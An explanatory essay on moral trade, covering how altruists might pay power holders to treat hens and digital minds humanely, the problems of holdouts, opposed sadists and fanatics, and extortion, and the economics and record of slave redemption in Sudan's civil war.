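Harstad compares buying a forest with renting it, which means paying the owner not to cut it for a fixed period. When the rental ends, the owner can cut, and the waiting game starts again. A purchase ends the game, but the buyer must then protect the forest from illegal loggers. Harstad concludes that buyers should tend to rent when protection would cost them much more than it costs the owner. This is often the case abroad, so they should tend to rent there and buy at home. By the same reasoning, an altruist might buy a nearby farm but pay a distant server company by the year, preferably on a long contract. A permanent contract, if available, would give the altruist the main benefit of a purchase without the need to run the servers.

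### Contracts that depend on everyone signing

To avoid paying the other holders and then depending on the last one to sell, the altruist could make every offer conditional on everyone signing. A holder who refuses then gets nothing, and the altruist doesn't risk spending 10 units on an incomplete abolition. Kominers and Weyl trace this idea to the economist Knut Wicksell in 1896.

They think this is unlikely to work unless the buyer has a good idea of what each seller needs. If 100 sellers each have a 95 percent chance of accepting, the chance that they all accept is less than 1 percent. For a 50 percent chance that 999 sellers all accept, each would need to be 99.93 percent likely to do so. The buyer would also be tempted to make a better offer to anyone who refused, so a seller who expected this would refuse.

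The altruist could require fewer signatures. If each holder has a 95 percent chance of accepting and the contract takes effect once 90 percent have signed, success among 999 holders is practically certain. But this helps only if the altruist would be satisfied with 90 percent. If the remaining holders could take over the mistreatment the others gave up, the contract would achieve little.

The other option is to remove the individual veto. Kominers and Weyl (2011), in *Concordance Among Holdouts*, propose making a single offer to all the sellers, who would decide collectively whether to accept. If they did, each would receive a share at least as large as the best estimate of its loss based on the others' information, so a holder couldn't raise its payment by exaggerating its own loss. In the base example, the altruist might offer the group 15 units, 50% more than their total costs.

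A government can impose a decision of this kind within its own country. Kominers and Weyl mention that farmers in eighteenth-century Britain voted on whether to enclose land. In a multipolar world, though, nobody can force a powerful state or AI system to accept a vote it has lost. Compulsion could also leave a holder with unusually large losses worse off, and the sale would then no longer be a moral trade for that holder.

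### Agreements made before holders know their position

Forethought's March 2026 essay on early agreements suggests another way to lower the price, which is to make deals before people know how a decision will affect them. At that stage, they can't hide that information or use it to bargain. Suppose humane treatment is equally likely to cost each future holder 0.005 or 0.015 units. Before learning which, each expects to lose 0.01, so all of them might accept 0.011 for a binding promise. The altruist would then pay 11 units in total, but would have to pay 15 after the holders knew their costs. According to Forethought's summary of the essay, deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit more than bargaining power.

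The essay's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each has a 50 percent chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources and otherwise ends up with 1. If each values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much rather agree to take 5,000 each. Once either side thinks its chance of winning is above about 92 percent, it will no longer accept an even split. Similarly, an altruist who wanted the eventual winner to promise humane treatment would do best to ask while each side still feared losing.

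An early deal could also give the altruist more money in the situations where it needs it most. In Forethought's example, Clara cares more than David about having resources if they turn out to be able to relieve a lot of wild animal suffering. David agrees to pay her in that case, and she pays him otherwise. The altruist in the base example could make a similar deal if humane treatment were equally likely to cost 5 or 150 units in total. Its 100 units wouldn't cover the higher cost, but it could agree to pay someone 60 units if the cost turns out to be low and receive 60 if it turns out to be high. It would then have either 40 or 160 units, enough in either case.

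Early sellers may not understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests letting courts or AI judges cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time. It also considers capping the share of their future resources that people could commit, for example at 10 percent. Humane treatment at 0.01 percent of a budget would fit easily under such a cap, but a holder who sold a promise of humane treatment for very little might later ask a judge to cancel the sale.

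A person who doesn't know which power holder they will be might agree to terms that are fair to every power holder, but this uncertainty gives them no selfish reason to protect animals, because they know they won't be one. Forethought suggests that early agreements could forbid people from using the resources they gain to do what others consider serious wrongs. Such a rule could cover the mistreatment of animals and digital minds, but somebody would have to ask for it and perhaps pay for it. If the rule needed everyone's consent, any one party could hold out for better terms, which Forethought recognises as a problem for collective deals.

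## Holders who oppose the protection

An opposed holder, who wants the mistreatment itself or objects to the remedy, may reject any offer the altruists could make for humane treatment. An indifferent holder would accept a large enough offer, though it may ask for more than the altruists can give.

Suppose an altruist and an opposed holder care only about m, the number of digital minds that suffer. The altruist's utility is −m and the opposed holder's is m, so any agreement that benefits one harms the other equally. Money doesn't help, because each would spend it only on changing m. If the altruist offers 5 units to free 1,000 minds, the opposed holder will accept only if it can use the money to make more than 1,000 others suffer.

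Tomasik expects gains from compromise whenever two sets of values are not complete opposites. In his example, ecologists and animal welfarists both do better by compromising than by fighting, partly because the ecologists wouldn't mind much about losing some of the insects. If each side wanted exactly what the other hated, an even split would be worth no more to either side than an even chance of winning everything.

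A deal becomes possible when both also want other things and the altruist cares more about the suffering than the opponent does. Suppose the opposed holder would give up 5 units of other spending to keep 1,000 minds suffering, and the altruist would give up 8 to free them. Any price between 5 and 8 leaves both better off. With the figures reversed, the altruist could offer at most 5 to a seller who wanted at least 8. Even a possible deal may be a poor bargain, since 5 units would buy humane treatment from 500 indifferent holders at 0.01 units each. (A holder might also only pretend to enjoy cruelty, hoping that someone will pay it to stop.)

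### What opponents want and what they might accept instead

Sadists enjoy causing or watching suffering. Altruists could offer them a program that screams convincingly but feels nothing, in place of a digital victim. *What is malevolence?*, an overview of research on cruel and exploitative personality traits, cites experiments suggesting that this wouldn't be enough, because it matters to sadists that the victim really suffers. Sadists can't see whether a program feels anything, so a good imitation might satisfy those who believed it was real, but an honest altruist couldn't tell them it was.

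Some sadists might prefer to lose the desire to cause suffering. According to the same overview, one study found that even people with relatively strong dark traits rated those traits below the midpoint of a likeability scale. Sadists who want to lose the desire might accept the protection in exchange for a cure. However, Althaus and Baumann (2020) noted in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that no established treatment existed. Other sadists are content as they are.

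People who want wrongdoers punished may take no pleasure in the punishment. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, distinguishes sadists from fanatics who believe it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer. An unfeeling copy of an enemy is useless to such a fanatic, because the real enemy escapes punishment. The likely victims here are people, or digital copies of people, rather than animals such as hens. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and not endlessly, so a prison might satisfy them. Fanatics, however, may count everyone who disagrees with them as a wrongdoer and regard any compromise as betrayal. An argument based on their own beliefs might work better than money. For example, Christianity and Islam reserve the final judgement for God, and most believers would consider a man-made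 hell blasphemous.

A holder who enjoys being master over others is probably easier to satisfy, because obedience doesn't require suffering and a program that feels nothing can be as obedient as a miserable one. In the Sentience Institute poll that Shulman cites, large majorities wanted AIs to be subservient and also opposed torturing them, so many people must hold both views. An unfeeling program fails as a substitute only if the holder's pride depends on the servants minding their servitude. Buying off several such holders with honours or palaces may also be expensive, because a bigger palace for one makes the others' seem smaller.

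Some holders may object on religious or ideological grounds to giving animals or machines any moral standing. The fanaticism essay suggests that some would regard extremely happy digital minds as abominations. If they want no such minds to exist, an altruist who only wants to prevent mistreatment can agree, since a mind that nobody creates cannot suffer, but an altruist who wants to fill galaxies with happy minds cannot. Other objectors might tolerate a gentler training method as long as no law mentioned machine rights.

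Offering these objectors money could backfire. Tomasik points to research on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for ordinary goods. Offering people cash to give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise, though they are more willing to concede one sacred value in return for another. An altruist might therefore do better to offer protection for a holy site than to offer money.

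People who love wild nature usually don't want animals to suffer, but they want ecosystems in which animals do. Tomasik suggests that some would be content with lifelike robot animals that stop feeling when something eats them, or with simulations of the original wildlife that skip the computations for suffering. These substitutes could satisfy people who want the spectacle, but not those who think real predation deserves respect. Even people in the second group might give up some of the insects.

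Rivals, who want resources and harm nobody, don't belong in this group, and neither do some conquerors. According to a comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, "pure conquerors" would have no reason to want eternal suffering for its own sake and would in principle be open to moral trade.

### Bidding against an opponent

In a variant of the base example, an opposed holder that also has 100 units replaces one of the 999 indifferent holders. If it refuses to sell at any price but cares only about its own territory, a thousandth of the beings go on suffering, and the altruist still protects the beings held by the other 998 for about 10 units. A sadist who wants to watch the victims might behave this way.

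An opponent who cares about what happens everywhere can also pay indifferent holders to reject the altruist's offer. Suppose the opponent will pay each holder up to 0.01 units to carry on as before. A holder who takes the opponent's payment also saves the 0.01 units that humane treatment would cost, so the altruist has to offer just over 0.02. This doubles the altruist's total bill to about 20 units. If the opponent will pay up to 0.05 per holder, the bill is about 60 units, and at 0.09 it takes the altruist's entire fortune.

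The opponent pays nothing in any of these cases, because each holder takes only the better offer. The opponent can make protection several times more expensive and still keep its 100 units, while the altruist's money goes to holders who don't care either way.

The outcome also depends on who bids last. If both sides spread 100 units evenly over the 998 holders, each side can offer each holder about 0.1, and the opponent wins them all because humane treatment costs a holder an extra 0.01. If the altruist bids after the opponent has committed to those offers, it can win 907 holders by paying each slightly more than 0.11, leaving the opponent with 91. If the altruist commits to its even offers first, the opponent can win all 998 for about 90 units.

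More generally, let altruists own a share *a* of all resources and opponents a share *o*, and suppose both sides spread everything they have evenly over the indifferent holders. If humane treatment takes up a fraction c of a budget, altruists can outbid opponents everywhere only if

a > o + c(1 − a − o)

With no opponents, this condition is the same as the earlier break-even rule. If opponents are as rich as altruists, the condition fails no matter how little humane treatment costs. Adding more holders helps only if they bring in more altruists' money than opponents' money.

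The altruist and the opponent could both save a lot by not bidding against each other. If each left 499 of the indifferent holders to the other, the altruist could protect half of the beings for about 5 units and spend the rest on something else, but the beings in the opponent's half would get no protection. Like Ord's proposed deal between opposing charities, this agreement can benefit even people who disagree completely, as long as they wouldn't just spend the savings on opposing each other again.

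Fanatics may refuse a truce or break one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics' threats are easier to believe than their promises, because the other side knows that the fanatics consider it evil. Nazi Germany, for example, invaded the Soviet Union two years after signing a non-aggression pact with it.

### How common ill will is

In one study that *What is malevolence?* cites, over 16 percent of more than 37,000 respondents agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. A respondent could have had a particular enemy in mind, so the answer doesn't establish a general taste for cruelty. *What is malevolence?* also reports that about 3 percent of people who took personality tests on DarkFactor.org gave sets of answers it considers concerning for anyone with significant influence over advanced AI. People who choose to take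 such a test may differ from the public.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment. Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The other two were about a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted agreement only from people who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

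| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that causes deserving people eternal pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These percentages come from the 1,084 respondents who passed the researchers' checks for attention, honesty and consistency. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample passed. Of those who did, 51 percent agreed with creating hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent also thought that at least 1 percent of people deserved it. Many respondents therefore answered carelessly or liked the idea of hell without wanting to put people in it. The researchers suspect that some people rushed to earn more per hour and misread the hell question as asking whether they disapproved of evil people.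 The online samples also weren't representative of their countries.

Wanting to create hell correlated only weakly with sadism (r = 0.25). Its correlations with several measures of fanaticism were between 0.26 and 0.37. One of those measures was agreement that society should always uphold the respondent's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree with them.

None of these questions is about animals or digital minds. The Sentience Institute poll is closer to the subject, and 75 percent of its respondents opposed torturing AIs. The remaining quarter or so could include people who were unsure or who thought an AI can't feel torture, so that figure is more an upper limit on the share who are hostile than an estimate of it.

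### From survey answers to the conduct of the powerful

Most people who agree with an extreme statement in a survey would probably balk at carrying it out. Someone who ticks a box in favour of hell doesn't have to build it, watch it or pay for it. The fanaticism essay replies that powerful AI could remove this safeguard. If holders only have to tell an AI what they want, acting on a wish may become as quick and abstract as answering a questionnaire.

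People who hold power may also differ from people who answer surveys. Althaus and Baumann think cruel and manipulative people might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because narcissistic and manipulative people are often obsessed with power. They report that Hitler had the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. They also cite accounts that Mao enjoyed watching torture.

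The evidence is hard to interpret. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may notice cruelty more in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in those who did more good. Some dark traits, such as impulsiveness and recklessness, also make people worse at gaining and keeping power. But the effect of selection could be large. If one person in 1,000 opposed the protection and opponents were ten times as common among the powerful, a world of 1,000 holders would have about ten opponents. One altruist could not outbid ten equally rich opponents who were willing to spend what they had.

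People who are cruel to one group aren't necessarily cruel to every other. *What is malevolence?* mentions that Hitler was a vegetarian for moral reasons and described animal slaughter to his colleagues over dinner to put them off meat. Even while his regime was murdering millions of people, he might have been willing to sell an altruist protection for hens, or even to be an ally in protecting them.

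### Whether goodwill outweighs ill will

The case for optimism starts from the view that people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, most people want things to go well for those they care about and have no particular wishes for anyone else. Even in the hell survey, at least three-quarters of respondents in every country fell outside the group the researchers found concerning. Regimes with fanatical ideologies control only a small fraction of the world's economic output. Even weak goodwill can be enough. A holder with 100 units who would give up 0.011 of them for the hens' sake will adopt humane methods without any payment.

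Pessimists can point to history. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. The researchers made these classifications themselves and call many of them uncertain. Still, such figures are hard to explain by laziness. A population can be kind on average and still suffer terribly if its cruel members gain power or inspire others to follow them.

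Technology could also make intentions matter more. As people learn to prevent disease, hunger and accidents, a larger share of the remaining harm will be intentional. The fanaticism essay makes this argument about humans, but it also applies when altruists buy protection. If they succeed in paying indifferent owners to change, a growing share of the remaining suffering will be on the territory of opposed holders. Even if goodwill outweighs ill will in the world as a whole, altruists could therefore be unable to buy out the worst cases.

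### Why a tiny opposed share could dominate

A holder who opposes the protection can try to cause as much suffering as possible, whereas an indifferent owner causes it only as a side effect of business, which limits the amount. The opposed holder can copy digital minds with few resources, doesn't need them to do useful work, and might be able to design them to feel more pain than any animal does.

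Suppose the suffering from mistreatment on each ordinary holder's territory counts as 1. The opposed holder runs 1,000 times as many minds, each suffering ten times as intensely, so its territory counts as 10,000. Before any deals, the total is 10,999. The altruist then reforms its own farms and servers and pays the 998 indifferent holders to do the same. Humane treatment now covers 99.9 percent of the world's territory, but total suffering has fallen by only 9 percent.

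The same thing can happen to an otherwise flourishing future. If a unit of resources can produce r times as much bad as good, opponents who hold a share of 1/(1 + r) can cancel out all the good that the others create. If r is 1,000, that share is just under 0.1 percent, so one holder in 1,000 would be enough. Forethought raises the possibility that some bads take far fewer resources to create than any goods that could make up for them, but nobody knows whether this is true. If r is close to 1, a small group of opponents can cancel out only about as much good as its own resources could have produced.

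The outcome also depends on how easily opponents are satisfied. A sadist whose pleasure wears off after ten victims might accept very little in exchange for sparing another 990. Fanatics are less likely to be satisfied with a few victims, according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, because moral aims tend to grow with the resources available. The essay warns that fanatics with 1 percent of the reachable universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

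Other holders could try to use force to stop those who oppose the protection. But defence may be easier than attack in future, especially across space. Outsiders may also think they have no right to interfere, or doubt that the digital victims can feel anything. North Korea, for example, has an economy of about $30 billion and an appalling record on human rights, but its ability to threaten enormous damage helps keep stronger countries out.

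### When a majority forbids what a minority values

If most citizens of a country dislike torture even slightly, they can vote to outlaw a sadist's private server without paying for the sadist's agreement. The sadist loses by its own standards, so this isn't a moral trade, but it protects beings whose owner would refuse every offer. The public still has to pay for enforcement.

Majority rule works against altruists when their aims are unpopular. Suppose 100 citizens vote on whether to ban a sanctuary for happy digital minds. Sixty of them mildly dislike the idea and would each give up 1 unit to be rid of it. Ten altruists would each give up 20 units to keep it, and the other 30 don't care and don't vote. The ban passes by 60 votes to 10, even though the altruists lose the equivalent of 200 units and the majority gains only 60.

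If payments were possible, the altruists could give each of the 60 opponents 1.5 units to drop the ban. That would cost 90 units and leave all 70 people better off. But a country may forbid selling votes, and some of the 60 may regard the question as sacred. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that people may vote to show loyalty to their social group. A small payment might not make up for looking disloyal.

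Legislatures can sometimes find a compromise that reflects how much each side cares. Tomasik imagines a robotics company whose very effective training algorithm makes its robots suffer. Campaigners want a complete ban, and after a long fight the two sides agree that the company may use the algorithm only where it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps its most valuable uses, and far fewer robots suffer.

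A ban can also change what people want. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy as a defining part of its religion. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government to end the practice, the church's president announced that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A lasting ban on cruelty to digital minds might similarly reduce the number of people who want to be cruel to them, but a lasting ban on giving them any protection might reduce the number who care about them.

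## Threats and payments that create more victims

A holder may deliberately cause mistreatment without wanting it for its own sake. If an altruist pays to end mistreatment, an indifferent holder can start mistreating animals or digital minds to collect the money.

This temptation grows with the price. In the base example, humane treatment costs each of the 999 indifferent holders 0.01 units. At a price of 0.011, a holder gains only 0.001 by selling it, which hardly justifies opening a second farm. If holders bargain hard and get 0.055, each farm with caged hens earns its owner 0.045 beyond its egg income, so even a farm that would otherwise lose 0.02 becomes worth opening. If every holder opens a second farm, the altruist has 1,998 farms to pay for. Its 100 units would cover about 1,818, and the owners of the other 180 would have a reason to keep their hens caged and wait for more money.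 Without the extra farms, the altruist could have protected every hen for 55 units.

### Telling an offer from a threat

Many philosophers start from the test in Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). Under this test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other person worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave them better off.

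But "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick counted it as a threat because he thought the right comparison in such a case is with whichever of these the slave would prefer.

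A farmer who wants money to open the cages is making a threat by the moral standard if caging hens is wrong. The baseline, meaning what would be expected to happen without payment, is a more useful comparison for an altruist deciding whether to pay. If the hens would have been caged anyway, paying to free them leaves them better off than if the altruist had never existed. If the farmer caged them to get the payment, they suffer because the altruist was willing to pay.

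The baseline can be very hard to establish. Suppose the company with a million programs already trains them gently, at an extra cost of $50,000 a year. It announces that it will switch to the harsh method unless someone covers the difference. Some customers might leave in protest. If losing them would cost the company $45,000 in profit, switching would still save it $5,000. It would have switched even without an altruist, so the announcement is an offer. If losing them would cost $60,000, switching would lose the company $10,000, so the announcement is a threat. An accountant can check the $50,000 against invoices, but not how customers would react. The company has a reason to give a low estimate of the lost profit, and its managers may not know the true figure themselves.

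A company can also do harm just by waiting for an offer. One that was about to adopt the gentle method may delay after hearing that the altruist pays companies to switch. It threatens nobody and treats its programs no worse than before, but they go through another year of harsh training because the company hopes to be paid.

### Alice, Bob and threats that someone carries out

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he doesn't value. Suppose she demands 5 units, and Bob would give up 8 to prevent the mistreatment. He loses 5 units if he pays, and the equivalent of 8 if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Either way, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice. An ordinary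 seller can't do this to a buyer, because if the coin collector and a coin's owner can't agree, the collector just goes home without the coin.

Once Bob has refused to pay, Alice gains nothing by mistreating the animals, so he might expect her to drop the threat. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that groups may be able to modify themselves or make binding commitments so that they carry out their threats anyway. If Bob has also bound himself never to pay, neither can back down, and the animals suffer for nobody's benefit.

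Even a few executed threats could cancel out the gains from trade. Suppose the future would achieve 30 percent of its possible value without trade and 80 percent with it, but executed threats use up 1 percent of all resources. If a unit of resources spent on harm does as much bad as a well-spent unit does good, the loss is about 1 percentage point. If it does 50 times as much bad, the whole gain from trade disappears, and if it does 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing.

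Harm could count for this much because it matters more morally than an equal amount of good, because it takes fewer resources to produce, or because there is a limit to how good a future can be but no similar limit to how bad it can be. For each of the main types of moral view, the essay examines whether trade would lead to a mostly great future, meaning one with most of the value it could have had, if carrying out threats used a small but meaningful share of resources.

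| Moral view | Mostly great future? |
|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling; people subtract bads from goods before applying it; bads don't weigh heavily | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |
| Value has a ceiling; people count goods and bads separately | Unlikely |
| Value has no ceiling; bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain |
| Value has no ceiling; bads weigh heavily | Unlikely |

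In a big civilisation, it matters a lot whether people count goods and bads together or separately. Suppose goods can add at most 100 to the value of the future and bads can subtract at most 100. A civilisation produces a million units of good and 10,000 of bad. Someone who subtracts the bads from the goods first gets 990,000, which is over the limit, so they score the future at 100. Someone who counts them separately gets 100 for the goods and minus 100 for the bads, a total of zero. If there were no limit on the bads, this second total would be minus 9,900.

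If nobody could make such threats, the only difficult cases left would be views with linear preferences, which are hard to satisfy through trade anyway. Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. This is especially true for people who mainly want to prevent mistreatment, since their views usually give heavy weight to bad outcomes.

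An altruist can also lose a lot to threats that nobody carries out. Forethought suggests that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others, so extortion would tend to move resources away from them. If the altruist in the base example gave in to 20 threats at 5 units each, they would have nothing left to spend on humane treatment.

### Buying captives' freedom in Sudan

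Payments can create victims even without threats, because sellers respond to demand. During Sudan's civil war of 1983 to 2005, the government armed militias from the Baggara, a group of cattle-herding Arab tribes. The militias raided Dinka villages in the south, stole cattle, and took women and children as slaves. In 1995 the charity Christian Solidarity International (CSI) began paying for captives' release, a practice known as slave redemption. *My Career Redeeming Slaves* (Eibner, 1999) describes how Eibner ran these operations for CSI. In April 1999 he took a bag of cash to a trader who had brought back 316 people. The price was 50,000 Sudanese pounds each, about $50 or the cost of two goats.

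Appiah and Bunzl's *Buying Freedom* (2007), a collection of essays on slave redemption, opens with an analysis by the economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger. They treat redeemers, who buy slaves to free them, as extra buyers in a market. Redeemers' purchases raise the price of captives, which leads slaveholders to buy fewer but gives raiders a reason to capture more people. The size of each effect depends on how strongly slaveholders and raiders respond to the price.

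To put this in symbols, suppose that each dollar added to the price makes slaveholders want d fewer captives and makes raiders capture s more people. If redeemers free R people, then

fall in the number held = R × d/(d + s)

extra captures = R × s/(d + s)

In an example from *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*, Cowen and Tabarrok start with a price of $15, at which slaveholders hold 1,000 people. Redeemers' purchases raise the price to $30. Slaveholders now want only 600 captives, but raiders capture 2,200 people instead of 1,000. The redeemers free 1,600, of whom 1,200 would not have been captured without the redemptions. The number held falls by 400, a quarter of the number freed.

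Redemption works better if raiders can't capture more people, however high the price goes. A companion diagram, Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best When the Supply Curve for Slaves Is Perfectly Inelastic*, fixes the number of captives at 1,000. The price rises to $50, and redeemers free 800 people while slaveholders keep 200.

In *Fusion*, Bunzl recalls hesitating to donate $50 because he feared it would cause more people to be enslaved than it freed. He learned from economists that in most circumstances, buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new captures, and probably fewer.

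Redemption can still increase the number of people held in slavery if the redeemers run out of money. In Cowen and Tabarrok's example, suppose raiders capture 2,200 people because they expect redeemers to buy 1,600, but the redeemers can afford only 900. The raiders sell the other 1,300 to slaveholders for whatever they can get. Without redemption, slaveholders would have held 1,000.

The number of people held can also rise if large raids cost less per captive than small ones. Suppose a raid costs $3,000 and captures 100 people, but slaveholders will buy only 50 of them, at $50 each. The raid would bring in $2,500 and lose $500, so raiders wouldn't attack. If redeemers promise to buy another 30 at the same price, the raid brings in $4,000. Raiders then attack, and 50 people who would otherwise have stayed free become slaves. The standard analysis excludes this case by assuming that each additional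 capture costs more than the last.

### When the price doesn't rise

Defenders of redemption in Sudan pointed out that the price of captives had not gone up. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) explains why this doesn't show that redemption was harmless. In its model, raiders must spend time looking for buyers, and redeemers shorten the search.

A raider with a 1 in 12 chance of finding a buyer each month waits 12 months on average. If redeemers double that chance, the average wait falls to six months. Suppose a payment loses 2 percent of its value to the raider with each month of delay. At capture, a future payment of $50 is then worth about $39 with a 12-month wait and about $44 with a six-month wait. Redeemers have therefore made raiding more attractive, even though the price is still $50.

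Redeemers in this model free more people than raiders capture in the extra raids, so fewer captives end up with slaveholders. But redeemers who pay only the market price can't free anyone who is already working for a slaveholder. A slaveholder who values a captive's work at $80 won't sell for $50, but a raider will, because the raider has no use for the work.

Paying slightly more than $80 would persuade slaveholders to sell too. Raiders would then face more competition and might wait longer for a buyer, so they might capture fewer people. A higher price could thus be a sign that redemption was working.

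A fall in the number held isn't necessarily worth the extra captures. Bunzl notes that counting only time in slavery treats enslaving two people for six months each as no worse than enslaving one person for a year. That comparison is wrong if much of the harm happens during capture. In Sudan, raiders often killed the men, burned the villages, and beat or raped the captives on the way north. In Cowen and Tabarrok's example, three more people are captured for each one-person fall in the number held. Rogers and Swinnerton advise "extreme caution" in such cases, though they think redemption may be less risky when traffickers trick people into leaving home and the worst abuse comes later.

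### What happened in Sudan

Nobody has established whether redemption increased raiding. CSI said that raids had declined since 1998 even as it freed more people, but Rogers and Swinnerton note that several other efforts to stop the raids were under way. Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002) adds that southern rebels began arming young Dinka cattle guards in 1999, which made raiding more dangerous. UN staff unofficially reported fewer raids in 2000 than in 1999. Researchers had almost no systematic records of who had been captured, so they couldn't separate the effect of the payments from other causes.

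The evidence on prices is mixed too. CSI paid about $100 per person until 1997 and about $50 afterwards, according to Christianity Today. Rogers and Swinnerton cite the Sudanese scholar Jok Madut Jok, who found that the price stayed around $50 and that local families welcomed the foreigners' help. But some families told Human Rights Watch that foreigners had made it more expensive to buy back their relatives.

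CSI's *30 years of slave liberation in South Sudan* denies that the charity created a demand for slaves. It argues that political, military and religious motives drove the revival of slavery more than money did. If so, paying for captives may have had little effect on the number of raids. Human Rights Watch agreed that the government used raids as a weapon of war, but feared that foreign money could make captives more attractive to raiders than cattle. It also feared that the money would undermine local peace agreements, under which the Baggara stopped raiding in return for grazing rights on Dinka land.

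Estimates of the number of slaves differ too much to show how much redemption reduced it. In 1999, Eibner put the number at about 100,000 or more and said that CSI had freed 15,447 people. De Waal, in *Exploiting Slavery*, thought perhaps 10,000 people were enslaved. A 2002 US State Department report, cited in iAbolish's *Slavery Report*, estimated that raiders had abducted between 14,000 and 200,000 people since the war began. CSI says that local leaders had recorded over 80,000 releases by 2005, and that the total passed 160,000 by 2025. Some of those released more recently were born in slavery.

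Some of the releases may have been faked. According to Human Rights Watch, investigations by the *Washington Post* and the *Irish Times* found that rebel soldiers had posed as Arab traders in some transactions. Rebel officials quoted in press reports also admitted that some of the children CSI and others paid for had never been slaves. In an account on ReliefWeb, CSI officials told a reporter that they photographed everyone they freed so that nobody could sell the same person twice, but a photograph doesn't prove that someone had been a slave. A fake captive costs the redeemer $50 but requires no raid, so fraud could waste money while causing less harm than the market model predicts.

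In March 1999, Human Rights Watch neither condoned nor condemned foreigners buying slaves' freedom. By 2002 it opposed the practice, though it accepted that families had good reason to welcome it. CSI has since replaced cash with cattle vaccines, but slaveholders value those too, so they could encourage slaveholders to acquire people much as cash could.

### Why hens and programs are easier to replace

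Raiding a village is dangerous, and each raid may make the next one harder. But breeding another hen costs about the same as breeding the last one, and copying a program costs very little, so s, the response of supply to price, is very large for both. An altruist who buys caged hens to free them may therefore leave almost as many in cages as before.

Paying for better conditions avoids part of this problem, because the farmer doesn't need to replace any hens. But the more the altruist pays above the farmer's cost, the more profitable it becomes to own a farm that qualifies. This gives the altruist a reason besides saving money to keep the price close to cost.

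### Ways to avoid rewarding mistreatment

There is little public writing on threats. Forethought says that authors are reluctant to share their research widely because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them, and that its own researchers haven't studied the subject in much depth. As a result, the main proposals are known mostly in outline.

The altruist could refuse to give in to any threat. If others are certain the altruist won't pay, they gain nothing by making threats. But near-certainty may not be enough. Suppose Alice demands 5 units from Bob, and carrying out her threat would cost her 0.5. The threat is worth making if the chance that Bob pays is more than 0.5/(5 + 0.5), or 1 in 11. An altruist who cares deeply about animals may find it hard to convince anyone that the chance is that low. Some animals would also suffer when a threatener goes ahead. And since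 offers and threats can look alike, an altruist who refuses all threats would turn down some genuine offers.

Another policy is to count every holder's caged hens before announcing any payments, then pay only for reductions from that count and ignore cages added later. This removes the reward for opening a new farm, as long as holders didn't see the announcement coming. But the count becomes less useful as businesses change. A farm that would have closed anyway can claim an improvement, while hens on a farm that opens later for ordinary commercial reasons get no help. Most digital minds may not exist when the altruist makes the first count. If the altruist later updates it to include them, holders will have a reason to treat their programs badly before the next count.

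The altruist could also buy the capacity for mistreatment instead of paying for better conduct. If the law allows only 1,000 farms, buying and retiring 100 licences permanently removes a tenth of the farms. Without a limit, the seller can replace what it sold. If a shed costs 0.5 units to build and the altruist pays 1 unit to demolish it, the owner can make 0.5 units by building another and being paid to demolish that one too.

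Rogers and Swinnerton suggest helping the Dinka move out of the raiders' reach, which would protect people without paying the raiders. They also mention paying the Baggara not to raid. That would reward restraint before anyone was captured, but other groups might then threaten raids to get similar payments. An advantage of the local peace agreements was that raiders stood to lose their grazing rights if they attacked again.

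Laws against extortion would help if courts could tell threats from offers and enforce their judgments. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevents harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable. Holders who expect to gain by making threats have a reason to stay out of it. In Sudan, the government responsible for punishing the raiders was arming them. It promised prosecutions in 1999 and 2001, but Human Rights Watch reported in March 2002 that nobody had been tried. With a law against the mistreatment itself, nobody would have to prove why a holder started it, but holders would have to accept that law too.

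*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Tobias Baumann, 2018) proposes a way to make threats less harmful. Someone adopts an extra goal, called a surrogate goal, so that others will threaten it instead of what that person originally cared about. For example, an altruist might come to care as much about keeping a particular stone intact as about protecting a group of hens, and so be willing to pay as much to save it. If the stone is slightly easier to threaten, an extortionist has reason to threaten it instead of the hens. If the altruist then refuses to pay, the extortionist may break the stone, but no hens suffer.

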